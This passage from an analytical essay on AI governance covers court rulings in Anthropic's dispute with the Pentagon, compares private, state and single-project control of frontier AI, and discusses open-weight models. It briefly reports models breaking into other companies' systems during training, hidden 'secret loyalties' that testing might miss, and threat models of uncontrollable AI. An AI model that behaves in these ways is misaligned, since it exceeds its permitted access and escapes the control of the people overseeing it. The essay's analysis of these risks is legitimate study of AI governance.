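| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Why officials acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
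| When officials had to hear Anthropic | Before they acted | Afterwards was soon enough |
| Result | Judge Lin set the designation aside | The panel upheld the exclusion, 2 to 1 |

Judge Lin blocked the measures provisionally in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Her main finding was that officials had retaliated against the company for its speech. On that claim, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the measures. The government then had to prove that it would have taken them anyway.

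The officials' own words and actions made it difficult to argue that Anthropic was a security risk. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael had written that the risk grew as it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The two restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk. The government also kept discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, which would be odd if it suspected the company of sabotage.

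Judge Lin also found that officials had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to respond before they acted. A hearing might have changed the decision, because the main concern in the memo was mistaken. Michael had warned that Anthropic could switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation, but Anthropic showed that it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government offered no evidence against this and argued instead that the company might sabotage a future version.

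Finally, she held that the designation violated § 3252, which she read as covering covert acts by hostile parties, not open arguments about a contract. The law also required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work, but he only asserted that none was available. Under the Pentagon's own rules, the risk assessment should have come from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while still negotiating with the company.

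The government conceded that no law authorised the boycott. Anthropic lost one argument, though. It relied on *Youngstown*, the steel seizure case, to argue that the president had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products, but Judge Lin found that it hadn't shown this.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled the other way on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote for the majority that Anthropic decides through training what Claude will and won't do, and that this can count as manipulating the product to deny some of its functions. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the main passages.

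For the same reason, Anthropic's lack of access to deployed models didn't help it. The Pentagon can't rely on systems "trapped in amber", so it will need new versions, which Anthropic will train. The majority thought Hegseth didn't have to use less intrusive measures and could make "a clean break" instead of examining every possible use of Claude by every contractor.

The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's campaigning on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a term the Pentagon considered essential. It also held that the need to act quickly justified excluding Anthropic before hearing from it. The company had since put its case to Hegseth, who refused in June to change his mind.

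Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" in the 2018 law had to mean something deceptive, because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In her view, Congress hadn't meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, appointed her, so the disagreement isn't simply partisan. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

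The majority has a point about new versions, because testing might miss behaviour that a developer has deliberately hidden, such as a secret loyalty. But that risk applies to every developer, and the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. All the major developers train their models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading Hegseth could probably exclude whichever of them he chose, much as in selective prosecution.

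The two courts' readings of the laws are compatible, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the courts disagree about why the government acted, even though Hegseth made both designations on the same day and Michael supplied most of the reasons for both. Anthropic's speech is hard to separate from its refusal, because much of what it said in public explained why it was refusing.

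### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It argued that the panel's decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians support the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

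Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case. He noted that it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The two sides do not appear to have settled. The government also appealed against Judge Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

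For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, while other agencies can still use it. The boycott has no legal force. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department told Judge Lin's court the § 3252 designation wouldn't stop military contractors from using Claude for other customers. That is much narrower than the measure Hegseth announced.

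### An elected government and a supplier's conscience

The principled case for the government is that voters can remove a president but not Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that control of the military belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief in Washington on the government's side. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

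Sympathy for Anthropic's two limits can obscure the strength of the Pentagon's case. Another company might forbid the use of its model to defend an ally that its founder dislikes, and a liberal who supported Anthropic would then want the elected government to prevail. Soldiers also need to know in advance that their equipment will work.

The government's best evidence is Michael's account of a meeting in December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If his account is accurate, Anthropic was asking for a say in operations as they happened, which would be very hard to justify during an attack. Judge Lin, however, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

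The case for the supplier is that declining to help is different from governing. Many American doctors refuse to take part in executions, and hardly anyone thinks this gives them control of the criminal law. Limiting use to "lawful" purposes is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the government's own lawyers usually decide what counts as lawful, sometimes in secret. Liberals believe some things are wrong even for an elected government to do, so an order from an elected official can't settle whether a company ought to help.

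The two positions are closer than the rhetoric suggests. Judge Lin wrote in March that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed the Pentagon could switch to a vendor that allowed "all lawful uses" (quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*). A supplier has a veto only if its customer can't go elsewhere, and Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon could. His complaint about a veto would be much stronger if Anthropic were the only company that could do the work, or if it could cut the Pentagon off without warning.

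A reasonable rule might let a supplier refuse to sell, or set its limits openly in advance, but not interrupt an operation already under way. Apart from the disputed phone calls, Anthropic's position was close to this. It stated its terms before signing, couldn't switch the model off, and offered to help with the handover. The rule wouldn't satisfy Pettit, though. If Americans are safe from AI surveillance only because one chief executive objects to it, they depend on his goodwill instead of the government's.

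### What other suppliers accepted

The Pentagon had other vendors. In July 2025 it gave Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's. Axios reported in February 2026 that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work.

OpenAI announced a deal for classified work on the night of 27 February, within hours of Hegseth's post. According to the excerpts it published, the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes, but the models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI added a clause in early March under which the Pentagon would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safeguards and involve staff with security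 clearances.

The weapons clause adds little to existing rules, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy. The surveillance clause is closer to what Anthropic wanted, although "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance that officials describe as incidental. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though he had an obvious interest in saying so. OpenAI's arrangement could still prove stronger than Anthropic's in one respect, because a company that runs the model itself may be able to detect and stop some kinds of misuse.

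The Information reported in April that Google had also agreed to classified use for any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly stated that Google's AI was not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful decisions. So the Pentagon seems willing to sign statements about surveillance and weapons as long as the company can't insist on its own interpretation of them. It may have objected less to the content of Anthropic's two limits than to a supplier being able to hold it to them.

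### A check that Anthropic could not enforce

Even while its contract was in force, Anthropic had almost no way to make the Pentagon respect the limits. Judge Lin described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon typed into Claude. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores, and the system couldn't block anything. If officials had used Claude to monitor Americans on a large scale, the company would probably have learned of it from press reports.

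Anthropic wasn't much of a check on the Pentagon, because it couldn't monitor how the military used its technology and asking about it turned out to be risky. According to media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the company raised concerns with Palantir, a military contractor, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the use. Michael still cited the episode as a reason to doubt whether the company would let its software keep working.

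Training gives a company more control, because a model can refuse a request even if nobody at the company knows about it. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Such refusals would enforce a ban on mass surveillance better than a contract could, although a model can't always distinguish surveillance from ordinary analysis when it is given only one piece of the work.

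But the D.C. Circuit treated training as manipulation. Anthropic's strongest argument in San Francisco was that it could not control Claude after handing it over. The less a company can do to enforce its limits, the more easily it can show that it poses no risk to the military, which gives companies a reason to choose limits that do little.

Anthropic made the disagreement public, at great risk to its business. Otherwise, few people outside the Pentagon would have known that the Pentagon wanted to remove a ban on mass surveillance from an AI contract. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs in Anthropic's support, as did 149 former judges. Other companies may not want to do the same as Anthropic. Trade associations told Judge Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment, and AI company employees said that the measures against Anthropic would discourage professional debate about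 the technology's dangers.

The courts protected Anthropic's speech more than its usage limits. Both agreed that the First Amendment covers its advocacy on AI safety, but neither held that a company has a right to keep selling to the government on terms the government rejects. Even Judge Lin's order lets the Pentagon drop a supplier that won't accept "all lawful uses", as long as officials don't punish the supplier for explaining its refusal.

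## Company control and state control compared

The number of AI developers matters as well as who owns them. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, the Pentagon could turn to three other suppliers, and Anthropic could keep selling to everyone else. If one organisation had built all the country's frontier AI, neither side would have had an alternative.

The debate is mostly about three arrangements. In the current one, several private companies compete. Under state ownership, the government would run one or more developers, by nationalising companies or founding its own. A joint national project would put all frontier development into one organisation, by merging the existing developers or closing all but one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that such a project might not need nationalisation, because the US president could try to use the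 Defense Production Act to make companies accept contracts with much the same effect.

| | Several private companies | State ownership | One joint national project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to coerce | Can refuse service, but can't arrest or tax anyone | The owner also controls the police and prisons | The same, and nobody else at home has comparable AI |
| Removal by voters | None, though voters can change the law | Indirect, through the government they elect | Indirect, and voters may not know what the project does |
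| Freedom to leave | Customers and staff can go to a rival | The same, if private rivals stay legal | Almost none inside the country |
| Competition | Real, but among few firms | Depends on whether private firms may compete | None at home |
| Secrecy | Trade secrets | Open-records laws, with exceptions for security | Probably classified |
| Legal duties to individuals | Contract, privacy and consumer law | Constitutional rights too | Constitutional rights, but hard to enforce in secret |
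| Ease of capture by one leader | Hardest, because he must win over several boards | Easier, if he appoints the director | Easiest, because one appointment covers everything |

State ownership gives voters more power than private ownership does to remove the people who control AI, and it places those people under more legal duties. The US Constitution binds the government but mostly doesn't bind companies. A private company can have its chatbot refuse to discuss a political party the company dislikes, while a public agency that did the same would probably violate the First Amendment. A classified project would lose much of this advantage, because citizens can't sue over something they never hear about.

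### Friedman and Thierer on private ownership

The economist Milton Friedman gave the classic liberal argument for private ownership in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). He thought political power was hard to divide, while wealth could spread without anyone losing it. A large economy can have many millionaires, but a country probably has room for only one outstanding leader, and local governments tend to lose power when the central government gains it. Private owners of wealth can therefore offset the power of the state, but if the state holds the wealth too, Friedman thought, concentration of power seemed almost inevitable.

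Friedman's main example is a person who wants to campaign against the system he lives under. In a socialist country, a supporter of capitalism would depend on the government for a job, paper and a meeting hall. In a market economy, a campaigner only has to persuade a few rich people to back him, or a publisher that his book will sell. A paper merchant will sell to the communist *Daily Worker* as readily as to the *Wall Street Journal*.

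Friedman also gives two historical cases. He says the BBC, then a government monopoly, kept Winston Churchill off the radio from 1933 until the war because his views were too controversial. He overstates this, since Churchill made a few broadcasts in those years, including one in November 1934 about the danger from Germany. Starting in 1947, Hollywood studios blacklisted about 150 writers as suspected communists. One of them, Dalton Trumbo, won an Oscar under a false name, and by 1959 blacklisted writers had reportedly written at least 15% of current films. Producers wanted good scripts, so the blacklist cost them money, and Friedman doubts that a government film industry would have hired the writers.

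Friedman did not think private ownership was enough to make a country free. Tsarist Russia and fascist Italy both had largely private economies. He said only that he knew of no politically free society without something like a free market.

In June 2026 Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute made a similar case about AI, in response to Senator Sanders's plan for public ownership. He objects to nationalisation and government shareholdings for three main reasons. Officials would have to decide which companies and technical approaches deserve support, although some of today's leading developers were unknown a few years ago. Companies would put their effort into pleasing politicians. Officials would also gain influence over what AI systems tell people, which he considers a threat to free speech.

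The second reason has the best evidence. Thierer quotes the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on state-owned firms that suffer from "politically motivated ownership interference". He also describes how the Trump administration used its special share in US Steel to keep a loss-making Illinois plant open. If a government can keep a steel plant open for political reasons, it could presumably also stop an AI model from criticising the government.

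His evidence on speech supports his argument less well. He cites the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences because he disliked their coverage. The broadcasters' private ownership didn't spare them the threat, but it meant the chairman had to make it in public instead of giving an order.

### Five companies and one powerful customer

Friedman's argument depends on buyers and sellers having others to trade with, which protects each from coercion by the other. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that only five companies control the foundation models (large general-purpose models) that other products are built on. New rivals can't easily join them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of chips and as much power as a city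 of a million people.

The companies have plenty of other buyers. Anthropic could afford to lose its Pentagon contract, but not the other customers that Hegseth's boycott threatened. So the protection Friedman described worked in that case only with a court's help, and it would be weaker for a company that earned most of its money from the military.

AI companies depend on the government for more than sales. Every company that trains frontier AI needs export licences, permits for data centres and visas for many of its researchers, and being refused one could hurt far more than losing a contract. An official who controls these approvals has leverage even over a company with millions of private customers.

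Private power could also add to state power instead of offsetting it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on 272 experts, gives the example of the three largest AI companies gathering a critical mass of personal data and selling it to a government for surveillance. The companies and the government take part voluntarily, while the people under surveillance do not.

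The Hollywood blacklist is a better comparison for AI than Friedman intended. A few studios dominated the industry, and their leaders agreed on the blacklist after hostile hearings in Congress, though no law required it. The market gradually weakened the blacklist, but that took about 12 years, and the writers who kept working had to hide their names. That would be a long time to wait for competition to undo a bad agreement about frontier AI.

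### Illustration: how many companies give in?

A simple model with made-up numbers helps show the limits of what competition can prevent. Suppose a government asks each of *n* companies for something it shouldn't have, such as an analysis of which citizens support the opposition. Each company independently gives in with probability *p*.

The chance that a particular company refuses is 1 − *p*, so the chance that they all refuse is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The government therefore finds at least one willing supplier with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. It gets control of every company with probability *p*^*n*. With *p* = 0.5:

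| Number of companies | At least one gives in | All give in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 88% | 13% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Having five companies instead of one makes the government much less likely to control all frontier AI, but it does not make misuse harder, because the government is almost certain to find a company that will do what it wants. Making companies more willing to refuse would help less than one might hope. If each had only a 10% chance of giving in, a government that could ask five would still find a supplier 41% of the time.

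The results change when all the companies face the same pressure. Suppose each has a 10% chance of giving in during quiet times and a 90% chance during an emergency, and the two are equally common. On average, each company still gives in half the time. But during an emergency, the chance that all five give in is 0.9^5, or 59%. Averaged over both periods, the government has about a 30% chance of controlling every company, roughly ten times the figure for independent companies. Its chance of finding at least one supplier falls to 70%, because in quiet times the companies tend to refuse together. If the companies always made the same choice, having five would be no different from having one.

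The companies in the Pentagon dispute clearly didn't decide independently, since OpenAI announced its deal within hours of Hegseth's move against Anthropic. Three of the four suppliers accepted "all lawful uses" in some form. Four companies are too few to estimate *p*, but the outcome fits the model because the Pentagon got its suppliers without getting every company to agree. Punishing one company in public may also be an easy way to raise *p* for the rest.

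The model assumes that all companies have equally good AI, which affects both results. A willing supplier whose AI is two years behind is of limited use to a government that wants to outwit its opponents. If one company is far ahead, a government that controls it has most of what a monopoly would give it, however many others exist. When several companies have similarly capable AI, those outside the government's control can sell theirs to newspapers, courts and opposition parties. They also employ people who understand the technology well enough to notice abuse by a rival.

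### The case for public ownership

Supporters of public ownership object that nobody elected the people who run AI companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs. He cites an Anthropic researcher who works on AI despite putting the chance that it kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Ackerman thinks that if the companies' own staff believe this, they shouldn't be the ones who decide whether to continue.

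Many readers took the column as a call for a bailout. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) replied that the owners should get nothing. He calls the issue a "sovereignty question", meaning that either the public or the companies will rule, and proposes using the Defense Production Act. That law would be a poor choice because it no longer lets the government requisition property.

Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues on more economic grounds that if the executives are right that their products will ruin a great many people's livelihoods, they can hardly call it unfair for the public to take part of their companies. Some executives have considered the idea themselves. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in March 2026 that he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government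 Will Nationalize AI*.

In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), the data scientist Nathan Sanders (not the senator) and the security expert Bruce Schneier propose a more modest plan, an "AI Public Option". Public institutions would build and run their own models, and private companies would have to match them to win business. They prefer this to the senator's plan because a government that owned half of the AI companies would profit from weak regulation. They argue that Norway's oil fund has made the Norwegian government slower to act on climate change and hasn't made the oil companies greener.

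Their example is Apertus, a language model that Swiss public researchers trained on properly licensed data with an existing public supercomputer. Apertus is unusually transparent, but Sanders and Schneier admit that it doesn't seriously compete with the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This is a problem for their plan, because a public model can only put pressure on private companies if customers might switch to it. When *Build AI by the People, for the People* set out an early version of the proposal in 2023, a competitive training run cost upward of $100 million, which a government could easily afford. But Belfield expects cumulative investments of hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. A cheap public model could still be good enough for schools or tax offices, and it would give them an alternative if private companies imposed bad terms.

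In August, Schneier and Sanders (2026) went further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They suggested turning the companies into national laboratories if investors abandoned them, and running the data centres like local water or electricity utilities. Investors haven't abandoned them yet. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. But the plan is worth having ready, because a government rescuing a failing AI company in a hurry probably won't take much care to protect civil liberties.

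### Does public ownership bring public control?

State ownership of an AI developer gives power to the officials who run it, and voters have only weak control over them. Americans choose a president every four years based on the economy, immigration, abortion and much else, so they can't vote separately on whether a government laboratory should help the police read messages. Even *Build AI by the People, for the People* concedes that the US government is not "a perfect beacon of transparency" or a reliable keeper of people's data.

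This difficulty is acute in Ackerman's plan. He objects to the AI industry partly because it is embedding itself in what he calls the Security State. Confiscating the companies would complete that process, because the developers would then have the same owner as the agencies that now have to sign contracts for AI. If AI really is a weapon of mass destruction, it matters a great deal which part of the government would hold it, and "the people" does not specify one.

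A legislature could try to solve this by making the public developer independent, as many countries do with central banks. The director could have a long fixed term, and the president could be barred from dismissing her without good cause. That would make the developer harder for one leader to capture. It would also make it harder for voters to influence through the president they elect, and no design fully meets both of these criteria in the table.

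Public bodies can be more open than private companies. A state-owned civilian laboratory that published its training data, its safety tests and a list of its government customers would be easier to check than any private company today. But a state-owned military laboratory could keep all of this secret, so disclosure rules probably matter more to individuals than who owns the laboratory.

When technical conditions allow only one producer, Friedman saw three options: private monopoly, public monopoly and public regulation. "All three are bad so we must choose among evils," he wrote. He leaned towards private monopoly, because governments are slow to give up control when technology changes. American regulators, for example, set out to protect the public from the railways but ended up shielding the railways from competition with lorries. Yet he accepted that regulation or public ownership could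 be the lesser evil if the service was essential and the monopoly's power was large. Frontier AI may well come to meet both conditions.

He would not allow a government to make competition illegal. He could accept a government post office, but not the law that stopped anyone else from carrying letters. He argued that if the post was a natural monopoly, no competitor would survive anyway, and if it wasn't, the government had no reason to run it. The AI Public Option passes this test because it adds a developer and bans none, but a joint national project does not.

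Friedman was writing about mail delivery. People who want a single project usually think a second developer would be dangerous, not inefficient, and his test doesn't measure danger.

### One Western project

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) compares having one AGI project with having several. By "Western" they mostly mean American, because they expect AGI to arrive too soon for developers outside the United States and China to matter. They describe the paper as a rough research note.

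A single project would concentrate power in three ways. It would have no Western rivals, so fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. The public would probably get worse access to advanced AI, because companies sell their best systems to avoid losing customers to competitors, while a monopoly can keep its best system to itself. The project would also be closer to the government, since a president with limited attention can involve himself much more deeply in one project than in five. Hadshar and Davidson think all this would make a coup or a permanent dictatorship more likely.

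A single project would reduce racing, in which developers neglect safety to stay ahead of one another, but the gain may be modest. Teams inside one organisation also compete, and regulation could slow a race between companies. Competition also sometimes improves safety, because companies have reason to scrutinise their rivals' systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

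A government project could either ease or worsen the race with China. Pooling all of America's chips would speed up the work and might lengthen America's lead, and a country with a long lead has time to pause when its AI becomes dangerous. However, China might respond by pooling its own chips, or blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, to slow the Americans down. Bureaucracy could also cancel out the gain from pooling. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically awkward to stop.

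It is similarly uncertain whether merging would improve security. A single project has fewer systems to defend and can use the government's best defences, but it is a more tempting target. Hadshar and Davidson suspect that merging would do more to keep AI from terrorists and minor states than from China, which is capable of sustained attacks and would have a stronger motive. They also think the government could provide good security for several companies if it wanted to.

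Hadshar and Davidson's strongest conclusion is that nobody should be confident that a single project would be good. Their best guess is that it would be bad on balance, because it would concentrate power. A well-designed project could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and could have rules against political lobbying or buying newspapers. But a company in a competitive market serves its customers because it would otherwise go out of business, while the project would do so only as "a matter of policy". Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop the project from dropping that policy once it had enormous power, and they have seen no plan with a convincing answer.

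They also reject the common view that a single project is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earned $300 billion and cost $100 billion to train, two developers could split the revenue and both make a profit. Governments will want to be involved, but they can use contracts, as they do with makers of fighter aircraft. The Trump administration's largest AI programme so far, the Genesis Mission, fits this view. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that the mission, led by the Energy Department, has over $5 billion for 278 research projects. It uses AI to speed up science and leaves frontier development to companies.

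### Replies to the analysis

The most serious reply is that each AGI project separately risks producing a system that nobody can control. One reader compared starting projects to drawing balls from an urn in which some balls are uncontrollable systems. If one such system would be a catastrophe that a good system couldn't undo, the world should run as few projects as possible. The arithmetic is the same as for companies that give in to a government. If each project has a 5% chance of producing an uncontrollable system, five independent projects have a 23% chance of producing at least one.

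More projects also mean more attempts to solve the problem, and a company that found a reliable method could show the others how to use it, or at least leave them no excuse for not having one. The projects also train their models in similar ways, so their risks aren't independent, and the risk from five is probably less than 23%. Neither point removes the problem, and how much it matters depends on how likely one thinks uncontrollable AI is. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from it below 10%, and say that someone with a much higher estimate might reasonably prefer a single project.

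The reader who suggested the urn applied similar reasoning to theft. Suppose a spy has a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single project. If there are three projects and dividing his effort gives him a 33% chance with each, he has about a 70% chance of stealing at least one model. Another reader objected that several projects are only as secure as the weakest. The reply was that security has to be good enough to keep out the attackers people worry about, but doesn't have to match a single project's. That's fair, but even the weakest company has to meet that standard.

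Some readers thought a bureaucratic project would slow AI down, and saw this as an advantage. Others feared that the president would choose a careless director. One participant came to think that two projects would probably be better than either one or six. This middle position deserves more attention, because a second developer provides a rival that can expose abuse, while each one after that adds less protection but about as much risk.

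Another reply accepts a single project but has several countries share control of it. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies. He thinks it would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by one state or by the big technology companies. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives a detailed version with nine founding countries. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most matters alone. Releasing a model or changing its basic aims would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of six of the nine countries. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have switches that could shut them all down.

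This would give Americans a protection that no domestic design offers, because a president who tried to use the project against them would have to get past governments he can't dismiss. It would protect everybody else less, because governments control the switches, and one that wanted to spy on its own citizens might find its partners willing not to intervene. The note tentatively favours the plan, but lists abuse of power among the plan's drawbacks compared with well-regulated private companies.

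### The Manhattan Trap

Most supporters of a national project want it so that the United States can reach superintelligence before China. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. But *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray, and *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration* (Coral) favours the Human Genome Project as a model instead.

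Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the comparison and argue that it defeats the case for racing. A race makes sense only if superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and if governments know this. They argue that these same assumptions imply three dangers that a winner would have to survive.

The first danger is war. If China believed that an American project would soon leave it defenceless, it would have good reason to attack the data centres before the work was finished. Tight secrecy wouldn't help much, because a project that large is hard to hide, and if secrecy were loose, China could steal the results and keep up. The second danger is losing control of the AI. A system strong enough to defeat any army would threaten its makers if it stopped obeying them, and a race leaves little time to make sure it keeps obeying.

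The third danger, which bears most directly on liberals, is that whoever controlled an AI that could overpower China could also overpower the rest of the United States. Supporters of the race want to save liberal democracy from a Chinese victory, but an American victory would leave democracy dependent on the goodwill of the few people in charge of the project. Those people would have built the AI quickly and in secret, without asking the public.

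Katzke and Futerman conclude that neither country should want to race if it can trust the other to hold back. In their example, both countries get 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each does best by copying the other, which game theorists call a trust dilemma. On these numbers a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. (If the chance is *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), and these are equal when *q* = 1/9.)

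This result depends heavily on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 9 points instead of 2, each country would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would not race before holding back itself. If it were worth more than 10, each would race whatever the other did. A leader who expects to control the superintelligence personally might well value winning that highly, even if it would be a disaster for his citizens. Katzke and Futerman treat each state as a single actor that wants to survive, so their model leaves out the conflict between rulers and ruled that makes their third danger so serious. They rely on inspections to build trust between the countries, but inspectors would have to satisfy leaders who may have private reasons to win.

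The argument also applies only to a project that is expected to bring a sudden leap in power. If AI increases its owners' power gradually, rivals can keep up, and an American project would be less likely to provoke an attack or to leave a few officials with power over everyone else. But then the United States would have much less reason to merge its AI companies into one.

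## Spreading AI widely as a check on the state

A single national project would put a country's strongest AI in one place. The opposite policy is to spread capable AI so widely that no government or company can get far ahead of everyone else. Supporters often call this "open" AI, but at least four separate things can be spread: model weights, access to models that companies run, the compute to train and run models, and ownership of the companies. A country can have plenty of one and almost none of another, and a government would interfere with each in a different way.

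### The argument from 2023 to 2026

The case for openness took its current shape in 2023, when governments were considering licences for frontier developers. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, responded to a white paper that proposed such licences. He compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen. He argued that nobody can guarantee that its users will do no harm with it, so a regulator who insists on safety has to keep the model itself from the public and let people use only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT.

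The company's staff could still retrain and study the full model, which would give them a great advantage over everyone else. Howard expected ambitious people to steal models, or to get jobs at the companies and government departments that control them. He thought a licensing board could become the most powerful group in the world. He wanted developers to publish their models, and governments to regulate harmful uses and require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure.

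Some of Howard's argument has held up poorly. He wrote that there was time, and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%. He also argued that using a model can do harm but developing one can't. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted that their models broke into other companies' systems during training, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026).

By 2026 the argument had moved from regulation to economics. In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak recalls the Californian hobbyists of the 1970s, who wanted small, cheap machines in place of IBM's mainframes and whose movement led to the personal computer. AI is moving in the opposite direction, towards ever larger data centres, because models improve with more computing power, data and electricity. On this account, power could become concentrated even without a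 licensing law. Barak works on AI safety and accepts that the risks are real. He replies that the Soviet spies of the McCarthy period were also real, and that Americans later decided they had given up too much liberty to catch them. He concludes that "No party should have a monopoly on intelligence", including the AI itself.

Barak doesn't say who would pay for the alternative. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski fears a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do leading research only if a few companies let them. He puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars, whereas Howard had assumed about $100 million. At that price, open developers need funding as well as freedom from government interference. Konwinski proposes a research commons with frontier-scale compute, paid for with public and philanthropic money. He admits it would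 not match the budgets of the largest companies, but hopes that scarcity would lead its researchers to ideas the companies overlook. Depending on public money would make the commons a weaker check on the state, because a government could cut its budget.

### Publishing the weights

A government can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. The export letter of June 2026 took Fable 5 away from what Anthropic called hundreds of millions of people, but it would not have affected copies on their own computers. Someone who runs a model at home leaves no chat records with a company for the police to demand. Outside researchers can examine published weights for a political slant or a secret loyalty without asking the developer's permission.

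These benefits depend on open-weight models being good enough. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tests two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks both hacking and general ability. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks, some of which keep their questions secret so that developers can't train on them.

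| What the tests measured | Source | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks | AISI | 4 to 5 months |
| Long attacks on a simulated company network | AISI | Almost 7 months for the better model |
| Hacking ability, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| Benchmarks with public questions | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months |
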